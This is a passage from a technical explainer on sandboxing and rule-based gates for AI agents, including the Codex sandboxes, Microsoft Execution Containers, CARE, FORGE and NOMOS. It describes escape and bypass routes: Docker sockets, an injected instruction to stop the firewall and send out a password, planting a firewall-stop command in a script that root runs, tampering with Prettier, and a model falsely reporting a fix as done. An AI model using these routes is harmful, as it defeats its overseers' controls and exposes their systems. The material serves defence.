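Here the whole file system is read-only except for `/srv/project`, where the command can write. The command can't see the host's other processes, and its private network isn't connected to the host's. Bubblewrap also sets a kernel flag called "no new privileges," which prevents programs such as `sudo` from gaining root rights.

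Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, lets a process permanently give up access to parts of the file system without needing root. Seccomp filters the system calls a process makes. It can block the call that opens a network connection, but it can't read the file name in a request to open a file, so developers usually pair it with another tool. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. OpenAI currently instructs Linux users to install bubblewrap.

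Bubblewrap depends on ordinary accounts being able to create isolated environments called user namespaces. Some Linux distributions restrict this because attackers have used user namespaces to exploit kernel bugs. OpenAI gives a `sudo` command that lifts the restriction. Running it weakens a protection on the whole machine in order to strengthen the agent's sandbox, so the administrator should decide whether to do it.

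All of these mechanisms rely on the host's kernel, so a bug in that kernel can let a process escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and virtual hardware, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine. But a virtual machine usually uses more memory and takes longer to start, and it doesn't contain the user's files and tools unless somebody puts them there.

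Process-level sandboxes also add some delay. Unsloth, which makes software for training and running models, reports that sandboxing in its own product adds 50 milliseconds to each tool call with bubblewrap, 110 with Seatbelt and 164 with Microsoft's system for Windows. A hundred calls on Windows would take about 16 seconds longer, which is tolerable when the model often takes several seconds per step.

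A sandboxed command can get work done through another program that hasn't inherited its restrictions. Programs on one machine often communicate through Unix sockets, which appear in the file system but act as connections. The container software Docker listens on one and normally runs as root. A command with access to Docker's socket can use it to start a container with write access to the host's entire disk. The process that writes to the disk is a child of Docker, so it has none of the sandbox's restrictions. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. Making the file system read-only, as in the bubblewrap example, doesn't prevent this, because Linux still lets a process connect to a socket on a read-only mount. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a separate allowlist for sockets, and the setting that bypasses it has a name beginning with `dangerously_allow`.

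### Three Windows mechanisms that OpenAI rejected

Windows has no single mechanism that does what Seatbelt or bubblewrap does. Wiesen's team considered three and turned them all down.

AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, enforces a real boundary in the operating system, but Microsoft built it for applications whose developers know in advance exactly what the application needs to access. Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers, build tools and whatever else the model decides to use, so nobody could list in advance what it would need. The same difficulty leads people to move from vetted functions to sandboxes.

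Windows Sandbox is a virtual machine that starts with a fresh Windows desktop and is discarded when the session ends. The isolation is strong, but Codex is supposed to work with the user's own files and tools, and someone would have to copy or connect them each time. Home editions of Windows also don't include Windows Sandbox.

The third mechanism, Mandatory Integrity Control, gives every process and file a level of trust, called an integrity level, and a process can't write to a file with a higher level than its own. The team could have run Codex at the low level and relabelled the user's project folder as low. But then any other low-integrity process on the machine could have written to the folder too.

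### Write-restricted tokens and advisory network limits

Wiesen and his colleagues then built a prototype that didn't need administrator rights. It depended on two parts of Windows. A security identifier, or SID, is the identity to which Windows attaches permissions. Every account has one, but a program can also create a SID that belongs to no account. A process token is the record of a running program's identity and privileges. With a write-restricted token, Windows makes two checks whenever the process tries to write:

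1. The account that owns the token must have permission to write.
2. At least one SID on a special list in the token must have permission as well.

The prototype created a SID named `sandbox-write` and gave it permission to write in the current project folder and any other folder the user had listed. It explicitly denied that SID write access to `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` inside the project. Each command ran under a write-restricted token whose SID list contained `sandbox-write`, the SID of the login session and the group Everyone. A command could therefore edit the project but not the user's other documents, even though the user could edit both. Because Everyone was on the list, commands could presumably still write to folders that any account can write to.

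The team could now restrict file writes but not network access. Windows Firewall was the natural tool, but adding rules to it generally requires administrator rights. The team instead set environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. One set the proxy for web traffic to a dead address on the same machine. Another replaced the program that Git uses for secure connections with a command that fails immediately. The team also put fake versions of two remote-access tools, `ssh` and `scp`, in a folder that Windows searches before the folders containing the real ones.

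These measures stopped most ordinary tools, but not programs that ignored the variables, called the real `ssh` by its full path or opened a connection directly. Wiesen calls the limits "advisory." Malicious code would easily get around them, and so would some legitimate programs with their own network code.

The prototype could also be slow to set permissions on a large project. Changing the sandbox's rules later meant going through the files again, whereas on macOS Codex only has to generate a different Seatbelt profile. The team could accept those problems, but it judged the weak network limits serious enough to justify a redesign.

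### Running commands as a separate user

Windows Firewall can't match on the list of SIDs in a restricted token, so no rule could use that list to single out the sandboxed commands. A rule for `codex.exe` would not cover the Git and Python processes that Codex starts, and a rule for `python.exe` would also block the user's own Python programs. A rule for the user's account would block the user's own network access too, and blocking port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, would affect everyone.

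The remaining option was to run the commands under a different account. In the current design, Codex creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. Firewall rules block all outgoing traffic from the first but don't restrict the second. Commands still run under a write-restricted token, but the token now belongs to one of these accounts.

This requires an administrator's approval during set-up. A separate program creates the accounts, stores their encrypted passwords where the sandbox accounts can't read them, and adds the firewall rules or checks the existing ones. It also has to give the sandbox accounts read access, because Codex is supposed to read whatever the user can read, and Windows normally prevents one user from reading another's personal folder. Granting this access can take a long time on a big disk, so it runs in the background.

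Starting a command also became more complicated. Codex runs as the real user, and Windows would not reliably let it start a process with a restricted token that belonged to another account. Codex now starts a small program, `codex-command-runner.exe`, as the sandbox user. That program creates the restricted token from its own identity and starts the model's command with it.

In the redesign, turning off the firewall could also remove the limit on the agent's own network access. Suppose db1 were a Windows server and the assistant were Codex. The sandboxed commands could read nearly every file that the user can read, and Windows Firewall would be the main thing preventing them from sending those files out. Stopping it would expose the server's services to other machines and also let the commands send out files. An attacker who planted instructions in a page the agent reads could tell it to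 stop the firewall and then send out the database password. The real db1, which runs Linux, would have the same weakness if its administrator used a firewalld rule to limit the agent account's network access.

The agent can't be allowed to change this firewall from inside the sandbox, however good the reason. Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor was that nobody can tamper with it, and here the monitor includes the firewall. Any Windows administrator can change firewall rules, so the scheme also requires that the sandbox accounts never be administrators.

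### What Codex permits by default

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* described the default limits and the reasons for them. The standard profile has three main rules in a Git repository, a folder whose history the program Git records.

Commands can write within the workspace, but `.git` and `.codex` are read-only. The `.git` folder can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, and `.codex` contains the agent's own settings. If the agent could write to either, it could arrange for code to run later outside the sandbox or give itself more permissions.

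Commands can read most files that the user can read, because compilers and build tools need libraries and settings from all over the machine. A narrower rule would break a lot of ordinary work. But commands may also be able to read files containing passwords or API keys, the codes that programs use to log in to online services.

Commands have no network access unless the user grants it, so they can't upload what they read or download a missing library.

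Users can write their own profiles. One for diagnosing faults on db1 could look like this:

```
default_permissions = "diagnosis"

[permissions.diagnosis.filesystem]
":root" = "read"
"~/.ssh" = "deny"

[permissions.diagnosis.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "write"
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

This agent can read the file system except for the user's login keys, and can write only in its workspace. Even there, it can't read or write files ending in `.env`, which often contain passwords. A more specific entry overrides a broader one, and if two entries name the same path, `deny` overrides `write` and `write` overrides `read`. The profile has no network setting, so network access stays off. According to OpenAI, if the administrator turned it on, she would also have to list the permitted domains, because a domain list without any `allow` entries blocks all requests to domains.

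OpenAI acknowledges that an agent can still do harm within the default limits. For example, many JavaScript projects keep a copy of Prettier, a code formatter, in the workspace's `node_modules` folder. An agent could add malicious code to that copy, and because Git often ignores the folder, the change might not appear in Git's list of modified files. If the user's editor runs Prettier on every save, the next save runs the malicious code outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions.

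Something similar could happen on db1. Suppose the administrator keeps her maintenance scripts in the workspace and root runs one of them every night. The agent can't stop the firewall itself, but it can add `systemctl stop firewalld` to that script, and root will run the command that night. A workspace is only safe to open to an agent if nothing outside the sandbox runs its contents without a check. OpenAI relies on the model's training to cover part of this gap, but tests by Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that training alone isn't dependable protection.

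### Microsoft Execution Containers

OpenAI had to assemble its Windows sandbox from parts because Windows offered no ready-made one for agents. Microsoft has since released one, called Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced a preview in June, and MXC became generally available on October 7, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. Microsoft's release post, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, describes customers who feel they have only two choices, one of which is to give agents unrestricted access and hope for the best.

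A developer lists the files, network destinations and other resources that an agent may use in a JSON file, a common text format for structured data. MXC translates the file into whatever restrictions the chosen container supports, and the agent can't change its own rights. Clubic, a French technology site, gives the example of an agent that may read a server's configuration but not modify it. There are four kinds of container:

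| Container | What separates the agent from the user | Typical use | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Restrictions on a process in the user's own environment | Running code that a model has just written | Windows 11, macOS, Linux |
| Session | A separate Windows account, desktop and clipboard | Long tasks and work in graphical applications | Windows |
| WSL | A Linux container running on Windows | Linux development tools | Windows 11 |
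| Micro-VM | A small virtual machine with its own kernel | The riskiest operations | Experimental |

The process container uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. IlSoftware.it reports that on Windows the container uses mechanisms based on AppContainer, the sandbox that OpenAI had considered too narrow for Codex, but Codex now supports MXC. An agent still gets stuck if the policy omits a file or service it needs, so MXC has modes that log operations the policy doesn't cover, which lets developers adjust it.

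A session container also makes incidents easier to investigate. Because the agent has its own account, the system can attribute each action to the agent or to the person. An agent in a separate session also can't read the user's clipboard or type into the user's windows. Blocking that typing would have helped with the misdirected keystrokes in AnovaX.

Containers for the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) became generally available shortly before MXC. Help Net Security's *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (2026) reports that a company can switch them off or limit where developers download container images from. Microsoft's security software can also record what a container does with files, processes and the network.

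Microsoft observes that models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes, which is the reason to use a micro-VM. The company recommends it for agents that handle sensitive data or run code from outside. Of the four containers, only the micro-VM was still experimental at the October release, so companies with the riskiest work have had to wait or use a full virtual machine. Microsoft also rents out separate computers in its cloud for agents, called Windows 365 for Agents.

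MXC protects only the agents whose developers have adopted it, and only the tasks they run in it. Clubic lists GitHub Copilot, Codex and OpenClaw among the first adopters, and Anthropic's Claude Code among those to follow. An administrator can't assume that another agent on a Windows 11 machine is in a container. Microsoft has said companies will soon be able to impose their own limits on process containers, whatever the developer's policy allows.

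### How much to put inside

Codex runs the model's commands inside the sandbox and leaves the harness outside, running as the real user. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) separates the two further. The harness, which can be Claude Code, Codex or a smaller one called Pi, sends every command to a separate Linux environment with access only to the folders and network hosts the user has allowed. One prototype uses WebAssembly, a format for running programs in isolation, another uses Apple's containers, and a third uses the virtual machine software QEMU. All three use the same protocols, so the user can change the isolation method without changing the agent.

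Strands Box, which Amazon's cloud division AWS released as a preview for Macs, runs the whole agent inside the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), the agent's commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic can only leave through checkpoints that apply a written policy. For services the user has configured, the agent holds placeholders instead of real keys, and the network checkpoint replaces them with the real keys in outgoing traffic. An injected instruction to print all the passwords would therefore reveal only placeholders for those services.

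Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that Strands Box relies on more trusted code than a simpler sandbox does, including complicated parts such as interpreters, and that a bug in that code could let an action bypass the policy. Anderson wanted the monitor to be small enough to test completely, and every added checkpoint makes that harder. Files the agent can access directly, with the user's permission, also bypass the checkpoints, so no rule can take account of what the agent did with them.

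A third program, the open-source nono, starts an agent with Landlock or Seatbelt restrictions already in place. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026) compares it with Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and NVIDIA's OpenShell.

An early design also separated the agent's add-ons from each other. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), first released as SecGPT, runs each third-party app in its own process with its own model and memory, so a malicious travel app can't read the email app's memory. A central hub passes requests between apps and asks the user to approve them. The isolation slowed most of the requests tested, but by less than 30% for three quarters of them. An agent that reads the web in one process and changes the firewall in another could benefit from the same separation, provided the hub doesn't simply forward injected text between them.

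NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them, has published a list of controls for coding agents, *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (2026). It treats these as mandatory:

- block network connections to arbitrary destinations;
- block writing outside the workspace;
- block writing to configuration files, wherever they are.

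The Codex defaults largely meet these, but the team's further recommendations go beyond the defaults. The team also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace and sandboxing the whole development program, including add-ons and start-up scripts, which a sandbox around the commands alone can miss. It prefers virtual machines to a shared kernel. The agent should receive secrets only when a task needs them, and old sandboxes should be cleared out before code and passwords accumulate in them. The user should approve each action that has to cross the sandbox boundary, because approval of a harmless connection would otherwise cover a harmful one later.

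Allowing only certain network destinations is weaker protection than it looks. GitLab, which runs agents for customers on its code-hosting platform, says an agent that takes over an allowed service "borrows its connectivity." If db1's agent may reach one internal server, and that server can reach the internet, the agent can exploit a flaw in the server to reach the internet too.

The GitLab sandbox can also fail open. For example, if the job lacks the rights to create the sandbox, GitLab runs the agent without isolation and writes a warning in the log. The task still succeeds, so people have little reason to check the log. Since version 19.6, an administrator can set the job to fail instead. Even then, GitLab can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container image, because it only checks that a program with the sandbox's name is present.

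### Repairing a firewall from inside a sandbox

Suppose the agent on db1 runs its commands with the bubblewrap settings shown earlier, and the model writes `sudo systemctl stop firewalld`. Because of the "no new privileges" flag, `sudo` exits with an error and the firewall keeps running. The model then tries the correct fix, a single rule that lets 192.0.2.15 reach port 5432. Adding the rule also requires root, so `sudo` exits with the same error.

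The sandbox also makes diagnosis harder. On many Linux systems, only root or the database's own account can read the firewall's rules and PostgreSQL's list of permitted addresses. The command `ss -tln` normally lists the ports on which programs are listening, but inside the sandbox's private network the list is empty, so the model could wrongly conclude that PostgreSQL isn't running. If the sandbox is a virtual machine, the model could even become root, stop that machine's firewall and tell the user that the job is done, although nothing on db1 has changed.

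A sandbox protects a host by preventing changes to it, but an administrator's job is largely to make changes. Sandboxes suit coding better, since most of the work happens in one folder and the rest of the machine can stay unchanged.

Loosening the sandbox doesn't solve the problem. If the administrator gave the agent write access to the folder where firewalld keeps its configuration, the agent could add a rule that lets in one address or a rule that lets in everyone. File permissions can't allow the first and block the second, because the kernel checks which file a process writes to, not what it writes. Codex also has a mode without any restrictions, `danger-full-access`, which would leave db1 as exposed as it was before the sandbox.

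The repair therefore needs a privileged helper outside the sandbox, such as `allow_inbound`. The agent can't run it through its `sudo` entry, because `sudo` doesn't work inside the sandbox. Instead, the harness could call the function, or a small root service could accept requests through a socket that the sandbox leaves open. OpenAI likewise combines the Codex sandbox with trusted services that control its own long-running agents.

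Codex also has rules that let commands starting with specified words run outside the sandbox, and OpenAI often prefers such a rule to a broader sandbox. A rule for `sudo /usr/local/sbin/allow-inbound` would be reasonable, but one for `sudo systemctl` would be too broad, as it was in the `sudo` list.

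## Checking every action against fixed rules

Restarting PostgreSQL on db1 is routine after an administrator changes a setting, but a restart during the nightly backup ruins the backup. The command is `systemctl restart postgresql` both times. A sandbox either allows the agent to restart the service or doesn't. A vetted function can check conditions first, as `allow_inbound` does when it checks whether firewalld is running, but someone has to build such checks into each function separately.

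A gate is a single program that checks each action the model proposes before it is executed. The program reads the action, its arguments and the current state of the system, and applies a written policy. It returns the same answer for the same inputs, and it can log those inputs and the rule it applied. An administrator who finds a bad decision can correct the rule and run the new version over last month's log to see which other decisions would change. The model's refusals are less predictable, since in tests by Cartagena and Teixeira they changed with the wording of the system prompt.

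### A gate as a function

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function that takes the name of a tool, its arguments and the state of the database, and returns either "allow" or "reject." Their gates never change anything and contain no language model. Adding a third answer for doubtful cases gives

g(tool, arguments, state) → {allow, ask, deny}

"Ask" holds the call until a person decides. Apart from this extra output, g is the authorization function σ of Bhattarai and Vu. The model supplies the tool and the arguments, but the gate has to read the state directly.

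For db1, the rules could look like this in Python:

```
def gate(tool, args, state):
    if tool == "firewall_status":
        return ALLOW, "this only reads"

    if tool == "open_port":
        if (args.port != 5432 or args.source not in OFFICE
                or not 1 <= args.minutes <= 60):
            return DENY, "only port 5432, office addresses, one hour"
        if state.session_has_read_web_page:
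            return ASK, "the address may come from a web page"
        return ALLOW, "within the limits"

    if tool == "restart_service" and args.name == "postgresql":
        if state.backup_is_running:
            return DENY, "a backup is running"
        return ASK, "a restart ends open connections"

    if tool == "stop_service" and args.name == "firewalld":
        if state.is_test_machine:
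            return ASK, "this turns off all filtering"
        return DENY, "the firewall stays on in production"

    return DENY, "no rule covers this action"
```

When the user tells the assistant to turn off the firewall, the model proposes `stop_service("firewalld")`. The gate denies the call because db1 is a production server. On a test machine, the gate requires the administrator to confirm the same call once before it runs. In an ordinary session, the gate immediately allows the narrow firewall rule for 192.0.2.15, but if the agent has read a forum page, a person has to confirm the address first.

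The gate stops the agent from replacing firewalld on the production server even when an administrator has a good reason to do it. She has to make the change herself, outside the agent, or change the rule. The last line of the policy makes it an allowlist, since any action without a rule gets "deny."

The state can also change after the check. If the backup starts a second after the gate reads the state, the restart still ruins the backup. The program that performs the restart should therefore block new backups until the restart has finished.

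### Prefix rules in Codex

The rules that let Codex run certain commands outside its sandbox are a simpler kind of gate. A rules file for db1 could contain these:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["systemctl", "status"],
    decision = "allow",
)
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["sudo", "/usr/local/sbin/allow-inbound"],
    decision = "prompt",
)
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["sudo", "systemctl", "stop", "firewalld"],
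    decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "Use allow-inbound to open one port.",
)
```

The three decisions correspond to allow, ask and deny, and if several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. Whoever writes a rule can add examples of commands that should or shouldn't match. Codex tests these when it loads the file, which catches some mistakes before the rules take effect.

Prefix rules are easy to read, but they can't express much. A pattern can't require that an address belongs to the office or that a number lies between 1 and 60, so the second rule leaves those checks to the `allow-inbound` program. The rules also ignore the machine's state, so `sudo systemctl restart postgresql` gets the same decision during a backup as at any other time.

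### When the check itself fails

A gate is a program, so it can crash or lose access to the data it needs. The harness then has to either let the waiting call through (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed).

Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open. If one of their gates crashes, the harness records the error and runs the call, so that a bug in a gate doesn't block legitimate work. This is defensible in an experiment with simulated airline bookings. On db1, anything that reliably crashes the gate would also turn it off. Failing closed has a drawback too, because if the gate breaks during an outage at night, the agent can't help with the repair. A reasonable compromise is to fail open for calls that only read harmless information, such as the firewall's status, and to fail closed for everything else.

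A gate can also fail open without crashing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) distinguishes a prohibition, which blocks a call while some condition holds, from a precondition, which blocks it until some condition holds. "Deny if a backup is running" and "allow only if no backup is running" give different results when the gate can't find out whether a backup is running. The prohibition lets the call through, while the precondition blocks it.

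If the backup program doesn't respond, `state.backup_is_running` in the Python gate above may be empty. Python treats an empty value as false, so the gate asks the user about the restart when it should refuse. The user probably doesn't know about the backup either.

### Four gates for an airline's booking agent

Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and changes reservations through tools. The agent receives the airline's policy as text, but the tools don't enforce it. The cancellation tool, for example, cancels any reservation that exists, much as `systemctl` stops any service for root. In 78% of the failures observed with OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, the database ended up in a wrong state but no tool returned an error, so nobody reading the transcript would have noticed.

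The four gates block

- cancellations that the policy doesn't permit, given the fare, the timing, the insurance and any flights already taken;
- baggage changes that charge the wrong price or remove bags against the policy;
- changes to the number of passengers;
- changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in the same session.

In 250 runs, the gates rejected 132 calls, and the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a repetition with 750 runs per condition, the gain was almost the same, at 12.3 percentage points. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

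Blocking a forbidden cancellation can help an agent succeed. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so the task fails if the cancellation goes through. If a gate blocks it, the agent can still find a permitted solution, although it doesn't always do so. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected at least one call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.

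In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents without the gate completed this task at most once in 16 attempts, and agents with it succeeded in all 16, because the gate checks the reservation itself rather than relying on the customer's account. A similar gate on db1 would check the company's inventory to see whether a machine is a test machine, whatever the user says.

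The four gates varied widely in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the correct solution to its task. All 161 of the cancellation gate's rejections were correct, compared with 2 of the baggage gate's 42. They conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for almost the whole gain. Its accuracy is well established, but its share of the gain is less certain, because removing it from a set of five candidate gates lowered success by only 2 points. Removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points. A rule that seems sensible can still block mostly legitimate work, so an administrator should check each rule's decisions separately.

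The gates also helped a stronger model, GPT-5.2, raising its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. However, Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, and the confidence interval for the gain extends down to 0.4 points. They also used the same 50 tasks to write and test the gates, and did not try stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt. Part of the improvement may come from the reason the gate returns, which shows the agent what it did wrong.

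Gates did not help in the benchmark's retail part, where the tools already reject most forbidden changes. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and a bug in one gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On db1, a gate that repeats the checks inside `allow_inbound` would also add little, but a gate would be more useful in front of a tool that carries out whatever root requests.

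### Scoring shell commands

An airline tool has named arguments, so a gate can look up the reservation number. But a shell command is a line of text, so a gate first has to work out what the command would do. CARE, the command checker by Liu and colleagues, does this in several steps.

It starts by normalizing the command, which means rewriting it in a standard form. It removes unnecessary quoting and wrappers that only start another command, and it decodes simple encodings. It doesn't run anything, and it keeps the original text for comparison.

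CARE then gives the command four scores:

- Syntax measures how suspicious the structure is, for instance whether one command passes its output to another for execution.
- Meaning depends on the kind of operation, from harmless reading to deleting files or gaining privileges.
- Paths depends on which files the command touches and whether it reads or writes them.
- Known patterns compares the command with 139 rules, most of them from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

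A weighted sum combines them:

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × syntax

CARE allows commands that score below 0.15 and denies those that score 0.35 or higher. If a command scores in between, CARE denies it when there is strong evidence against it, such as a write to a protected file. Otherwise, it passes the command to a language model, which denies it in uncertain cases. In one example, a command scored 0.60 for meaning and zero for everything else, for a total of 0.18, and the language model correctly denied it. CARE also denies commands it can't parse if they contain signs of high risk.

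Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. They report an F1 of 85.64%, a false-positive rate of 0.91% and an average delay of 2.32 milliseconds. The delay is short because CARE consulted the language model for only 23 commands. Without the model, the delay fell to 0.34 milliseconds, but CARE blocked 6 safe commands instead of 3. The meaning score contributed most, and removing it from the version without the model lowered F1 by about 27 points.

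F1 combines two kinds of error in one number, which makes it hard to see how many dangerous commands got through. If TP is the number of dangerous commands that CARE blocked, FN the number it missed and FP the number of safe commands it blocked, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

There were 220 dangerous commands, so TP + FN = 220. A false-positive rate of 0.91% among 329 safe commands means FP = 3. This gives

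0.8564 = 2TP / (TP + 223)

and so TP ≈ 167. CARE therefore missed 53 of the 220 dangerous commands, or about a quarter. The results table in the paper confirms this, with a detection rate of 75.91%.

When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for allowing a command from 0.15 to 0.10 in the version without the language model, detection rose to 96.82%. But the false-positive rate rose from 1.82% to 23.10%, and an agent isn't much use if nearly a quarter of its harmless commands are blocked.

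In a second test, RedCode-gen, Liu and colleagues took 600 commands that a model had written in response to harmful requests, and ran those that passed the check in an isolated container. They measured realised harm, the share of all 600 commands that passed and ran successfully. Without any check, it was 74.83%, because the remaining commands failed on their own. CARE without the language model reduced it to 37.33%, stopping about half of the commands that would have worked. Full CARE reduced it only to 52.50%.

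The language model approved commands that the fixed rules had flagged, possibly because the same model had written them. The 85.64% and 37.33% in the paper's abstract come from different versions of CARE, so an administrator has to choose between fewer false blocks and better protection against this kind of attack.

### How many blocks are correct

Forty percent of the commands in the main test were dangerous. In ordinary work, an agent would propose far fewer. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, and that full CARE performs as it did in the test. Of 100,000 commands, it would then treat them like this:

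| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous commands | 76 | 24 |
| 99,900 safe commands | 909 | 98,991 |

Only 76 of the 985 blocks are correct, or about 1 in 13. In general, if p is the share of dangerous commands, r the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of correct blocks is

r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Liu and colleagues give a similar example in which 1 command in 100 is dangerous. Out of every 10,000 commands, CARE would then block about 76 dangerous ones and 90 safe ones, so nearly half of its blocks would be correct.

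The estimate of 1 in 13 is rough because it depends on only 3 false positives among 329 commands. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.6%, so the share of correct blocks could be between 1 in 5 and 1 in 36. The rate also varies with the kind of work. On 300 ordinary shell tasks, CARE blocked one command. In tests where many safe commands looked dangerous, such as deleting temporary files, it blocked 8% to 13% of the safe commands. An agent that administers a server probably uses more of these dangerous-looking commands than one that edits code.

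The harm from false blocks depends on how the gate handles a blocked command. If it denies the command and the agent continues another way, losing 1% of commands may be tolerable. If it alerts a person each time, that person sees about twelve false alarms for every real one and may start approving commands without reading them.

The share of dangerous commands also varies. After an agent follows an injected instruction, many of its next commands may be harmful, in which case most blocks in that session are correct. Several blocks close together are therefore a better reason to alert someone than a single block.

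### Command text and effects

A checker that reads command text has to predict what the shell will do with it. The result can depend on variables, files and installed programs. An unlimited number of command lines can produce the same effect, so a list of dangerous ones is never complete.

The performance of text rules also varies with the source of the commands. On code from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits, 22 simple text patterns reached an F1 of 81.52%, compared with 66.33% for CARE. On the main test, the same patterns found only 17% of the dangerous commands. Liu and colleagues also cite a flaw in Claude Code versions before 1.0.93 that let some commands bypass a check meant to allow only read-only ones.

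Effects are easier to control than commands because there are fewer of them, and the kernel can block a change to the firewall however the command is written. A text rule that forbids `systemctl stop firewalld` is still useful because it catches the ordinary mistake and can give the agent a reason for the refusal. But protection against everything else requires denying the agent's account the right to change the firewall. Liu and colleagues recommend using CARE alongside sandboxing, not instead of it.

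Structured tool calls avoid much of the difficulty. A call such as `open_port(5432, "192.0.2.15", 30)` has one meaning, so the gate can check each value directly.

### What a single call cannot show

Even a call with clear arguments doesn't show whether the user typed the address or the agent found it on a forum page. It also doesn't show whether this is the first request for the port or the tenth renewal. Liu and colleagues say CARE isn't meant to stop attacks spread over several harmless-looking steps.

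The Python gate for db1 handles web pages crudely, by asking about every new port once the agent has read one. FORGE, a system by Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records what may have influenced each action. It keeps a graph in which every message, tool call and result is a point, and it draws an arrow from one to another if the first may have affected the second. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it against rules written in Datalog, a language for querying databases. A rule for db1 could be:

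```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a)    :- OpensPort(a), Tainted(a), not UserConfirmed(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and." The first line marks untrusted input, such as the forum page, as tainted. The second line spreads the mark to anything that depends on something tainted, so it passes from the page to the model's next message and from that message to the tool call. The third line denies a request to open a port if the request is tainted and the user hasn't confirmed it. A policy can also contain rules that allow actions. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, FORGE denies it.

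Rules can also use the same graph to require that actions happen in a certain order. In one case study, Palumbo and colleagues required a coding assistant to run security scans on its latest edits before it could publish them. On db1, a rule could block the renewal of an open port unless the user had asked for it again since the last renewal, which would stop the agent from making a temporary opening permanent.

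Tracking influence can block a great deal of legitimate work. FORGE assumes that each message from the model depends on everything the model has read, so after one web page, everything that follows is tainted. Palumbo and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and banking tasks while injected text tries to redirect it. GPT-4o ran the tasks with a defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results, and then with FORGE added:

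| Configuration | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| FORGE, blocking consequential calls after untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, checking the origin of individual arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Checking where each argument came from protects nearly as well as blocking every consequential call and lets almost twice as many tasks succeed. The success rate is still 21 percentage points lower than with no gate. On τ²-bench, where the rules concern business policy and nobody injects text, FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The effect varied by model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on airline tasks with FORGE than without. The check typically takes less than a millisecond.

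FORGE guarantees that a denied action never runs if every relevant action passes through it and the graph records every relevant influence. On db1, it would treat a shell command as one tool call and have only the command's text to check, so the agent would still need a sandbox. The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes in the policy.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a signed permission for each approved call. In its banking policy, the permission to send money covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds. Its gate also rejects a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text. With GPT-5.4, the gate cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 33.23% to zero, but it also lowered the success rate on attack-free tasks by 7.2 percentage points.

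*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that filters both the call to a tool and the tool's reply, so that protected records and fields never reach the model. The data owner sets the maximum permissions for any agent, and each agent's own policy can narrow those permissions but never widen them.

### Turning a written policy into rules

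Most organizations already have a policy in ordinary language, such as "ask the user before changing the firewall," and a language model can translate it into fixed rules. Yu and colleagues found that such translations often can't work as written, and built a compiler called NOMOS that checks them before use.

NOMOS splits the policy into clauses and uses a language model to turn each clause into candidate rules. The model must choose conditions from a fixed list. NOMOS runs the translation five times and keeps the candidates that most runs agree on. An ordinary program then checks each rule against the tool descriptions and repairs or rejects defective rules. The gate later decides on each call without using a model. It takes its facts from tool results and the user's messages, and ignores the agent's own claims.

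The model produced 79 candidate rules from the airline policy of τ²-bench, and 37% of them could not work properly. For the retail policy, it was 13% of 53. One retail clause requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have continued. Another defect was requiring confirmation for tools that only read data. On db1, the first mistake would block the firewall's status query until the agent knew the firewall's status, and the second would make the user approve every request to read the firewall rules.

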